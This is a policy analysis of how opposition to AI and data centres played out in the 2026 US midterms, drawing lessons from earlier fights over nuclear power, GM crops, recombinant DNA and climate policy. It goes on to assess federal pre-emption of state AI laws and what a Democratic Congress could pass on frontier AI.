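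CBS News found that most Republicans who voted in November opposed a new data centre in their area. They still voted mainly for Republican candidates, even though a Republican president had promoted data centres. In Texas, the campaigner Matthew Rodriguez said that rural people resented subsidies for data centres when officials were telling them there was no money for schools. "Data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down," he told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

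Some Republican politicians noticed this early. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley and other Republicans were worried about uncontrolled construction and rising electricity rates. By October 2026, a Trump-backed campaign committee was attacking Democrats over their links to data centres.

Members of Congress were more divided than their voters, most of all over data centres, the subject on which voters agreed most. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to score members from 1 for an AI sceptic to 5 for an AI "booster". On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

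Left-wing groups helped to organise the opposition, but the campaigns succeeded in Republican areas because conservatives had their own objections to costs, subsidies and the loss of land. This makes it harder to describe the campaigns as a victory for the left.

### The money and the candidates

The elections for Congress are much harder to interpret. AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $72.3 million over the whole campaign, according to Gage. Pro-industry committees accounted for $27.9 million of this, and AI safety and populist committees for $44.4 million. Critics of the industry therefore outspent its defenders, but much of their money came from Anthropic, an AI company that had given $40 million to the non-profit arm of Public First, the largest safety network.

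Most of this spending had little to do with the contest between Democrats and Republicans in November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal spending records up to late October. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5 per cent of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's frontier AI law, who lost.

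The November election results went heavily against the industry. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, backed losing candidates in competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Its most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, where it had spent at least $3.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and won. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

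Two populist committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted ten candidates in the general election, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The committees' lists total 11 names because both include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

A perfect record is less impressive in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) described the result as by some measures the party's best since Watergate. If the ten races had been coin tosses, the chance of a perfect record would have been about one in a thousand. But if each target already had a 90 per cent chance of losing without any spending on AI, a committee that did nothing would have had about a 35 per cent chance of a perfect record (0.9 to the power of ten). The real chance would be higher still if a national swing moved all the races in the same direction.

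Public First's results suggest that a candidate's party mattered far more than their position on AI. The network backed candidates from both parties who were friendly to regulation. Gage lists four of its Democrats, all of whom won, and five of its Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Support for regulation may still have narrowed the other Republicans' losses.

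Newsweek's finding that 13 of the first 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters has a similar flaw. We can learn very little from it without knowing what share of the Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters. If 80 per cent were, we would expect 12 boosters among 15 losers even if nobody cared about AI. Only two of the five Republican senators who lost had booster scores.

The most informative of the ten defeats may be that of Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain it. He lost his Los Angeles seat to Angela Gonzales Torres, a challenger from the left who attacked him for accepting support from an AI super PAC (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). But this is a single race, and voters may have had other reasons to prefer Gonzales Torres.

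Selective evidence can also mislead in the other direction. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggested that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with little to distinguish them. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult seats may have been more likely to try the issue. A fairer test would compare candidates in similar seats to see whether those who campaigned on AI did better than expected from their district's past votes.

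### How much AI mattered to voters

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than half of one per cent of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll before the election named either as their most important issue.

These figures are compatible because the polls asked different questions. In the exit poll, voters could call every issue on the list a major factor. In the earlier poll, they had to name a single issue without a list, and 22 per cent chose the economy. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who was angry about electricity bills but indifferent to chatbots could have answered yes.

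*AISN #85* reports that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry lobby group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that AI ranked last of the five issues in the exit poll. Merchant accepted that AI was almost certainly not what most voters were talking about, but he thought voters connected AI with inequality and the political power of billionaires.

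Campaign staff seem to have agreed with him. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its published guidance to outside groups for almost half of the key battleground races. One advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns had better reasons than most to study what moves voters, though they can misjudge it.

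Hashim seems right that AI did not decide most votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures are therefore better evidence of what opponents of AI have achieved than any candidate's victory, because voters were voting on data centres rather than choosing between parties.

### Blocking power and drafting influence

Most of these wins gave opponents the power to stop something. Fewer gave them a say in the detailed content of rules.

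| Win | Kind of influence | What it left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' and actors' contracts, 2023 | Drafting | Training AI on writers' scripts |
| Senate's 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws, 2025 | Blocking | What the state laws should require |
| California and New York frontier laws, 2025 | Drafting | Whether Congress will override them |
| Local bans and moratoria | Blocking | Where developers will build instead |
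| Voter approval of large projects in Wisconsin | Blocking | Which projects voters would accept |
| Conditions on tax breaks in Perry, Ohio | Drafting | Anything beyond the local projects |
| Advisory votes in Illinois and New Jersey | Neither by themselves | Whether officials will follow them |
| Defeat of pro-industry candidates | Neither by itself | What the winners will support |

The power to block something can lead to a say in writing its rules, as it did for the Hollywood unions. A town that can refuse a data centre can ask for lower noise, less water use or a larger tax payment in return for its consent. A town that has already adopted a permanent ban loses that advantage unless voters are willing to repeal it. Even a town that can bargain has little reason to ask for anything about the AI models the data centre will run.

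In Georgia, anger over electricity bills has given Democrats control of the Public Service Commission, the five-member body that regulates what the state's main electricity company can charge. They won two seats in 2025 with about 60 per cent of the vote, and a third in 2026 gave them their first majority in three decades. They can now help write the rules on how much of the cost of new power supplies falls on data centres and how much on households, though these rules govern electricity and not AI itself.

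Redrafting can also weaken a legislative victory. *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (Heer, 2025) cites a report that Governor Hochul had replaced the text of New York's frontier AI bill with language that technology companies favoured, although many of the original provisions survived.

Campaigning against data centres may be a poor way to influence the rest of AI policy. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, welcomed the campaigns but worried that they distracted from the wealth and political power of AI companies. A company that loses a site in Ohio can still lobby in Washington and decide for itself when a model is safe to release. But blocking enough sites would limit the company's computing power and slow it down, which some people worried about long-term risk would welcome.

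Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) pointed out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats won their new majorities in Congress with little agreement on AI policy. Candidates could campaign against data centres without deciding what a safety test should measure or who should run it.

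## What disputes over earlier technologies show

The campaigns against AI are too recent to show whether the power to block lasts or leads to influence over the rules, but older disputes have had decades to play out. Opponents of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and recombinant DNA all faced governments or scientists who mostly favoured the technology, and much of the American right rejected what scientists had found about climate change. Several of these groups still got most of what they wanted, which suggests that hostility does not usually deprive a side of influence.

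### Nuclear power in Germany and the United States

In early 1975 a few hundred protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-west Germany. Police cleared the site, but several thousand people came back, and the occupation lasted most of the year, until the state government agreed to a moratorium. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, judges that the protest worked only regionally. All the parties kept nuclear power out of the 1976 national election campaign.

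The conflict also gave the movement its own experts. Oeko-Institut's *Goodbye nuclear power* traces the research institute's founding in 1977 to the dispute at Wyhl. The institute provided counter-expertise, technical knowledge that critics organise so they can dispute official claims without relying on the industry for facts. Decades later, it was advising local authorities on the search for a nuclear waste storage site, according to its report *A twilight technology*.

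In court, opponents could make technical arguments to judges who had the power to stop construction. A 1976 law allowed the government to license a plant only if it had every safety precaution that science and technology permitted, which was so vague that judges had to decide what it required. In 1977 they suspended construction of four plants. By then politicians disagreed about nuclear power, and one court asked how it could identify the public interest when politicians had not. Only one plant closed for good because of a lawsuit, but delays and new safety requirements made nuclear electricity much more expensive. Kolb cites an estimate that it cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without them.

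The French movement against nuclear power was strong but had few legal openings. France had no atomic energy law, so opponents could challenge little except the licensing procedure. They sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost almost every time.

Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* compares the share of electricity that countries planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988. France planned 68 per cent and reached 70. Germany planned 47 per cent and reached 34, and this gap probably understates the shortfall because Germany expanded its plans after the 1973 oil crisis. The Netherlands planned 43 per cent and reached 5.

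Better arguments don't seem to explain why some anti-nuclear movements succeeded more than others, because movements across Europe used much the same arguments and even the same smiling-sun badge. Koopmans and Duyvendak think that a movement's success influenced public opinion more than public opinion influenced its success. In 1978 opponents of nuclear power slightly outnumbered supporters in France, while supporters led by 24 points in Italy. By 1987 supporters had a small lead in France, and opponents led by 46 points in Italy. People may stop seeing something as a problem when they can't do anything about it. The evidence comes from only eight countries. The Chernobyl disaster also happened between the two polls, but it can't explain why French opinion moved in favour of nuclear power.

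Kolb studied 18 countries and measured how much of its planned or existing nuclear programme each had given up before Chernobyl. Countries gave up more where politicians were more divided and the public more hostile, but the strength of the protest movement made no significant difference by itself. These factors overlap too much to separate reliably with only 18 countries. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

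German opponents of nuclear power gained control over national policy only when they entered government. The Greens, a party with roots in the movement, governed with the Social Democrats from 1998, and the coalition agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the plants' lives in 2010. It reversed itself within days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 and closed eight reactors that year, according to DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action*. The last reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

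The movement got the nuclear phase-out it wanted, but this may have harmed the climate, which the Greens also wanted to protect. WePlanet (2025), an environmental group that supports nuclear power, estimates the extra emissions from the phase-out at 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth nearly €74 billion at September 2025 prices for European emissions permits. The true figure depends on how long the reactors would have run and how much coal they would have replaced.

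American opponents of nuclear power never entered government as a party. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* divides them into two camps. One worked through institutions, joining federal licensing hearings and putting state-wide moratoria on the ballot. The other took non-violent direct action at nuclear plant sites. The first camp had technical help. In 1972, for example, the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used hearings to challenge the reliability of reactors' emergency cooling systems.

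Kolb judges that lawsuits had a moderate effect in the United States. Stricter safety standards in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of nuclear capacity, and tripled the engineering work. Some scholars conclude that utilities abandoned reactors because of cost, not protest. Kolb replies that protest contributed to the cost. American opponents therefore influenced how companies built reactors, and probably how many. They did not get a national phase-out, and the United States still has more reactors than any other country.

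Voting systems partly explain the difference. Germany's proportional system gives seats in parliament to a party with a small share of the national vote, so the Greens could bargain for a phase-out as a condition of joining a coalition. Americans who oppose a technology usually have to persuade one of the two main parties.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European officials at first supported genetically modified crops. Departments of the European Commission had treated biotechnology as an economic priority since the early 1980s, and the European Union (EU) began approving the crops in 1996, as Tiberghien and Papic describe. Officials and companies had also begun revising the EU's 1990 rules on releasing modified organisms, which they thought were too restrictive for European industry.

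Between 1997 and 1999 environmental groups mobilised and public concern grew. In June 1999 a few national governments led the Council of Ministers into an informal moratorium on new approvals, which lasted until 2004. The revision was supposed to help industry, but in 2001 it produced much stricter rules. Further laws required labelling and the tracing of modified ingredients through the food supply. Officials tightened the rules partly to restore consumer and market confidence, according to *Interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops*.

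Most Europeans who disliked the crops took no part in writing these rules and knew little about plant genetics. They still influenced the drafting, because ministers needed their votes and shops needed their business. Environmental groups turned this dislike into specific demands, and civil servants supplied the legal and scientific detail.

The EU's strict rules on genetically modified crops served opponents' main aim. By about 2018 only two EU countries grew the crops commercially, compared with 26 countries worldwide, and researchers and companies were applying for only about ten field trials a year across the EU. Since 2015 national governments have also been able to ban crops that the EU has approved. The rules did not win the public confidence that some officials had hoped for. Europe may also have lost knowledge, since few scientists gain experience of the technology when there are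 few field trials.

### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar and in Cambridge

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources, for example by putting an animal's gene into a bacterium. In 1974 researchers voluntarily stopped some of these experiments because they feared spreading dangerous organisms. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on how to resume them.

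The Asilomar conference's organising committee consisted of five scientists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that on the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, which said that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". One of the letter's writers, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. Yet the participants never formally discussed the letter.

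Only four or five people voted against the final statement, and at least one of them, James Watson, thought the proposed restrictions went too far. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it supported. Critics later described the meeting as an elitist process with a narrow agenda, designed to justify leaving science to scientists. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975, is more sympathetic to the meeting. The rules were cautious, and officials did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. The feared dangers never appeared, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015). The scientists may therefore have made good rules without involving the critics.

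Many of the same critics did much better in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a year later. Harvard planned to build a laboratory for the work there, and announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how Harvard biologists who opposed the laboratory invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. A newspaper story then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who knew nothing about molecular biology but had been picking fights with Harvard for years. (He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.)

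Vellucci asked what would happen if modified bacteria got into the sewers. His question made research policy a matter of public health, over which American cities have broad powers. In the summer of 1976 the council halted the research for three months and set up a citizens' review board. Its members included physicians, clerical workers, neighbourhood leaders and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist aligned with Science for the People.

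The board reported in January 1977. It allowed the research but recommended more restrictions than the NIH required, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. The city banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. David Baltimore, a Nobel prize-winner at MIT who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained that the city's ordinance banned work that the national rules allowed.

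In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge, although companies could build elsewhere and, because they received no federal grants, were not bound by the NIH rules. Biogen wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and an executive noted that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the neighbouring cities were unpredictable. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, but 200 residents came to a meeting and the city would not issue a permit. After a second dispute, in Boston, the firm moved to Cambridge in 1982.

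Biogen helped rewrite the ordinance for industrial production. The company agreed to inspections and to sterilising its waste, and in return it avoided a full annual public review of its permit. Vellucci cast the only vote against the new version. By the next year he was privately telling the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company's jobs and taxes. By 2024 about 90 communities around Boston had adopted their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research.

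The Cambridge critics obtained public oversight and safer laboratories. Those who wanted to keep the technology out of the city failed, and companies gained a say in the drafting. But the critics had far more influence than at Asilomar a year earlier, although their views and expertise had hardly changed. The main change was that they had found a council with the legal power to stop the work.

### Climate change and the charge of denial

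In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe, the Republican chairman of the US Senate's environment committee, brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Rejecting the science had not kept him out of climate policy.

Republicans could still block climate laws. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted by 219 to 212 to cap greenhouse gas emissions, with only eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never passed the bill. In 2022 Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy without any Republican votes. Republicans had given up their say over the law's details, but in 2025, after regaining power, they cut many of the subsidies short.

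Some politicians opposed climate legislation because they rejected the science, but others accepted the science and objected to the cost, or represented states that produced coal and oil. Many Democrats were also wary. In 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that exempted developing countries. Republicans might have blocked much of the legislation even if they had all accepted the science.

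Opponents of climate policy also took part in technical debate, and their case shows that dissenting experts can be politically useful even when they are wrong. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of well-connected physicists, some of whom had earlier defended the tobacco industry, publicised doubts about the evidence on warming.

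The historian Rutger Bregman thinks the left is now making the mistake with AI that the right made with climate change. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he shares Kagan-Kans's complaint that progressives have stopped engaging with the technology, and compares them to climate deniers who changed their objection each time the evidence went against them. Deniers said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that fixing it would cost too much. AI sceptics, he writes, first said that a chatbot could only imitate, then that it couldn't reason, then that no serious business would use it, and then that the industry was a bubble.

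Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, replies that critics are fighting AI companies, not ignoring the facts. She points to union organisers, campaigners against data centres, and her own efforts to influence rules on data and labour. Mind Matters (2026), published by a conservative think tank, also objects to the charge of denialism. It defines denialism as rejecting established facts, for example by claiming that AI systems never improve, and argues that most critics don't do this.

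Bregman's comparison works best for claims about what AI can already do. Anyone can check whether a model has solved a maths problem, and someone who invents a harder test after every success behaves much like the people he describes. The comparison works less well for forecasts. Bregman cites a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there is a 60 per cent chance of AI building more powerful AI on its own by 2028, but a critic could put the chance at 20 per cent without denying an established fact.

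Critics can test a product without working for its maker. Scientists in the German anti-nuclear movement examined the safety of reactors they wanted to close, which made it harder for the industry to dismiss them. Bender rejected Ethan Mollick's suggestion that critics test AI systems as hard as they can, because she does not consider it her job to do companies' testing for them. A movement that leaves all the testing to others can still bargain over working conditions, but it will struggle to challenge a company's claim that a frontier model is safe.

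Some conservatives use the climate comparison to dismiss warnings about AI. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* calls these warnings "the climate template", another exaggerated catastrophe used as an excuse to give the state more power. Hearing the comparison may therefore make people who distrust climate scientists more suspicious of AI safety researchers.

Bregman's comparison with climate deniers also gives little support to the claim that hostility to AI could shut one side out of governing it. He uses the comparison to warn that people who refuse to engage will lose their say, but those deniers kept their say for decades.

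### When hostility led to control, veto or absence

| Dispute | What the critics wanted | Their way into decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Germany | No reactors | Courts, then a governing party | Delay, then control |
| Nuclear power, United States | Safer reactors or none | Hearings, courts and ballots | Higher standards and costs |
| Modified crops, EU | No modified crops | National governments | Veto, then strict rules |
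| Recombinant DNA, Asilomar | Public participation | None | Absence |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Local safeguards or a ban | City council | A share in local rules |
| Climate policy, United States | No limits on emissions | Congress and the presidency | Repeated veto |

In each dispute, critics had influence when they could reach someone with the legal power to refuse what the industry or the scientists wanted. The critics who wrote to the Asilomar conference had no such ally, despite their expertise. Vellucci was not an expert, but he could work through a city council that had this power.

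Divisions among politicians helped to create these openings. German judges became bolder once the parties disagreed about nuclear power, and French opponents made no progress while most politicians supported it. Party conflict over AI could therefore help the industry's critics by giving them a powerful ally whenever their party was in office. But each new government can undo the last one's work, as the American climate case shows.

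Critics needed expertise mainly when they wanted to write rules rather than just stop something. European voters could halt approvals of new genetically modified crops without understanding genetics, but the Cambridge board had to study containment for months before it could recommend conditions for the research. If critics don't work out the rules themselves, officials or companies will, and the rules they write will depend on how much they fear the critics.

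A veto also suits some aims better than others. Opponents of nuclear power wanted fewer reactors, so every cancellation helped them. Opponents of climate laws wanted companies to be free to carry on as before, so they won whenever Congress did nothing. But inaction works against the critics of AI who worry about long-term risk, because it lets companies carry on developing more powerful models.

These disputes are a poor sample of opposition to technology, because historians tend to write about the dramatic ones. Kolb makes the same complaint about research on protest, which has concentrated on strong or successful movements. The cases can show that hostility doesn't have to lead to exclusion, but not how often it does.

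### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than nuclear power did. German opponents had 25 years between the occupation at Wyhl and the first phase-out agreement, and reactors worked on much the same principles throughout. Bregman writes that AI's capabilities are doubling every three months, citing METR's measurements of how long a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete by itself. At that rate, they would quadruple in the half-year that the Cambridge board took to set up and report. A city or a regulator could spend months studying one generation of models and then have to apply its rules to another.

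AI is also less tied to a place than nuclear power or biotechnology. People living near a reactor or a laboratory can object to it. They can object to a data centre too, but the company that uses it can train a model in one state and sell it everywhere. Bregman argues that if California stops data centres, companies will build them in Texas, and if Texas stops them, in Abu Dhabi. People made similar predictions about biotechnology, but they were wrong about Cambridge because firms wanted to be near its universities. AI companies have less reason to put their computers in any particular town.

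Local power may also be less secure over AI than it was over recombinant DNA. In the 1980s the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that federal law did not override a city's stricter health rules, and Congress never passed a recombinant DNA law that might have overridden local ones. The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025.

The concentration of AI in a few companies makes some kinds of control easier. A government that wants to regulate frontier models has to deal with only a handful of developers. Bregman points out that these developers also depend on advanced chips, which manufacturers make with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. By his figures, Europe has less than 7 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States 74 per cent, so Europe's control over supplies may matter more than anything it builds.

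The concentration of AI development in a few companies is mostly a disadvantage for experts who want to challenge them. The Harvard biologists who opposed their university's laboratory understood the experiments because they worked in the same field, often in the same building, and they could speak publicly without losing access to their own research. Independent scientists can test an AI model after its release, but to test it earlier they usually need permission from the company, which can refuse anyone it expects to be hostile.

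## What party division does to the governance of long-term AI risk

Nobody knows which party will govern the United States when the most dangerous AI systems arrive, so rules on long-term risk need to survive changes of government. The first federal rules, introduced by President Biden, lasted less than 15 months before his successor cancelled them, although by mid-2026 the new administration had restored part of them.

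### Reversal when power changes hands

In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of its safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would develop tests and run them on companies' models.

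Biden's order also dealt with discrimination by algorithms, workers' rights and privacy. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Idaho's legislators had agreed on a bill about algorithms only after its sponsor removed the part on bias. Biden's order kept provisions on discrimination alongside the safety tests, so Republicans who disliked those provisions had a reason to repeal the tests as well.

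After Trump won, it was unclear what would replace the order. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, predicted in November 2024 that he would probably repeal it, but noted that his advisers disagreed. Some opposed almost any regulation, while others, notably Elon Musk, were very worried about AI's risks.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the commerce secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (It has since acquired a third name. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and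 Standards for Super Intelligence.)

AI companies also changed their message. They insisted throughout 2023 that they were "pro-regulation", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, but under Trump they mainly argued that rules hold back innovation.

In June 2026, Trump signed the order on testing frontier models before release. It is weaker than Biden's order because it is voluntary, and narrower because it selects models by their hacking abilities. But it gives the government access to the models themselves, whereas Biden's mainly required reports about them. Neither order gave officials the power to block a release.

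The return to testing suggests that events limit how far policy can swing. An administration that had mocked safety worries came back to the subject once AI-assisted cyberattacks became a serious threat. The testing unit also kept working under its new name, and some companies voluntarily continued to give it access to their models.

Even so, more than 16 months passed between the end of one scheme and the order that began the next, and a similar gap would now be more dangerous. Irwin and colleagues describe a November 2026 report by METR on AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was now helping to develop AI. At that pace, these capabilities would improve about as much in 16 months without oversight as they previously did in 32.

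### Pre-emption and the state laws

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which is known as pre-emption. Congress can use this power to set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Most of the argument over AI pre-emption is about which Congress should choose.

Republicans and the White House have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the executive branch's attempts, none of which was a statute. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) covers an earlier push in Congress.

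| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar ban, meant for a defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | A task force to sue states, and a threat to broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
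| July 2026 | Draft policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No court ruling by late November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a narrower bipartisan bill | Under revision |

An executive order can't cancel a state law; it can only tell federal lawyers to sue and officials to withhold money. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, instead argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, even though Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

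However, legal threats can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

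The 269-page June draft showed how hard a compromise would be. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies in exchange for freezing state laws on AI development. Unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

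Their next attempt, the FRONTIER Act, stops states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That leaves most state AI law alone, including protections for children. But state laws on catastrophic risk cover little besides those three areas, so the clause looks very broad to someone worried about losing control of AI. California and New York require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

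The deadlock in Congress has therefore protected rules on long-term risk. If the ten-year ban had passed in 2025, the laws in California, New York and Illinois could not have taken effect. But unlike the federal government, states can't run classified tests of a model's hacking skills, restrict exports of advanced chips or negotiate with China.

Party conflict doesn't fully explain why Congress passed so little AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had left House committees by mid-September without reaching a vote of the full chamber. That same week, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders, who controlled the timetable, to demand action. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that dozens of bipartisan bills were ready, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders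 to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

### What a Democratic Congress can pass

Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The day after the November elections, Hashim expected Democrats to finish with as many as 56 senators, so they would need at least four Republicans to join them. He predicted that a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models and less pre-emption of state law.

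*How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) pointed out that Trump could veto such a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Even on Hashim's most generous estimate of 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House, so in practice the bill would need Trump's agreement.

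Hashim thinks Trump might come to accept AI regulation. Trump hates losing and could turn on the advisers who shaped his AI policy, while companies preparing for a possible Democratic president may soften their opposition. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, instead expects Trump's veto to push Congress towards light regulation. Londono's forecast is more likely unless there is another serious incident, because Hashim's depends on Trump changing his mind, and he was attacking AI "doomers" in September. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

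Democrats can also apply pressure without passing an AI law. Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. An investigation could make public the testing framework that officials have refused to release. Spending bills give Democrats leverage because a president who vetoes one risks shutting down parts of the government.

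Their own divisions may be as big an obstacle as Trump. Irwin and colleagues describe at least four camps:

- Progressives, led by Senator Sanders, want moratoria and protection for workers.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions, such as pacing advanced AI development instead of banning it.
- Incrementalists would begin with disclosure rules that some states already have.
- Allies of the AI safety groups want independent audits and limits on chip exports.

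A party insider told Irwin and colleagues that there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark".

Democrats were already arguing about AI in 2025, when Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) described a wing of the party that wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win data-centre jobs. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that campaign groups complained in January 2026 that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI were too close to the industry. Yet two of those leaders, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, signed the September letter demanding action on AI's dangers, so being friendly to the industry evidently didn't stop them from taking catastrophic risk seriously.

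Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to draw on this support. Her version would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies and make developers report near misses as well as incidents. The government could order a company to fix specific problems, or pause a model if its developer had failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. She cites the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a better successor without human help. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's staff described signs that it might soon.

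In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models during a bitter quarrel with the company. A law that lets officials pause a dangerous model could also let them punish a company they dislike. Democrats therefore have a reason to hesitate before giving Trump that power, and Republicans will have the same reason if a Democrat succeeds him. Clear criteria and quick court review would reduce the risk of such abuse.

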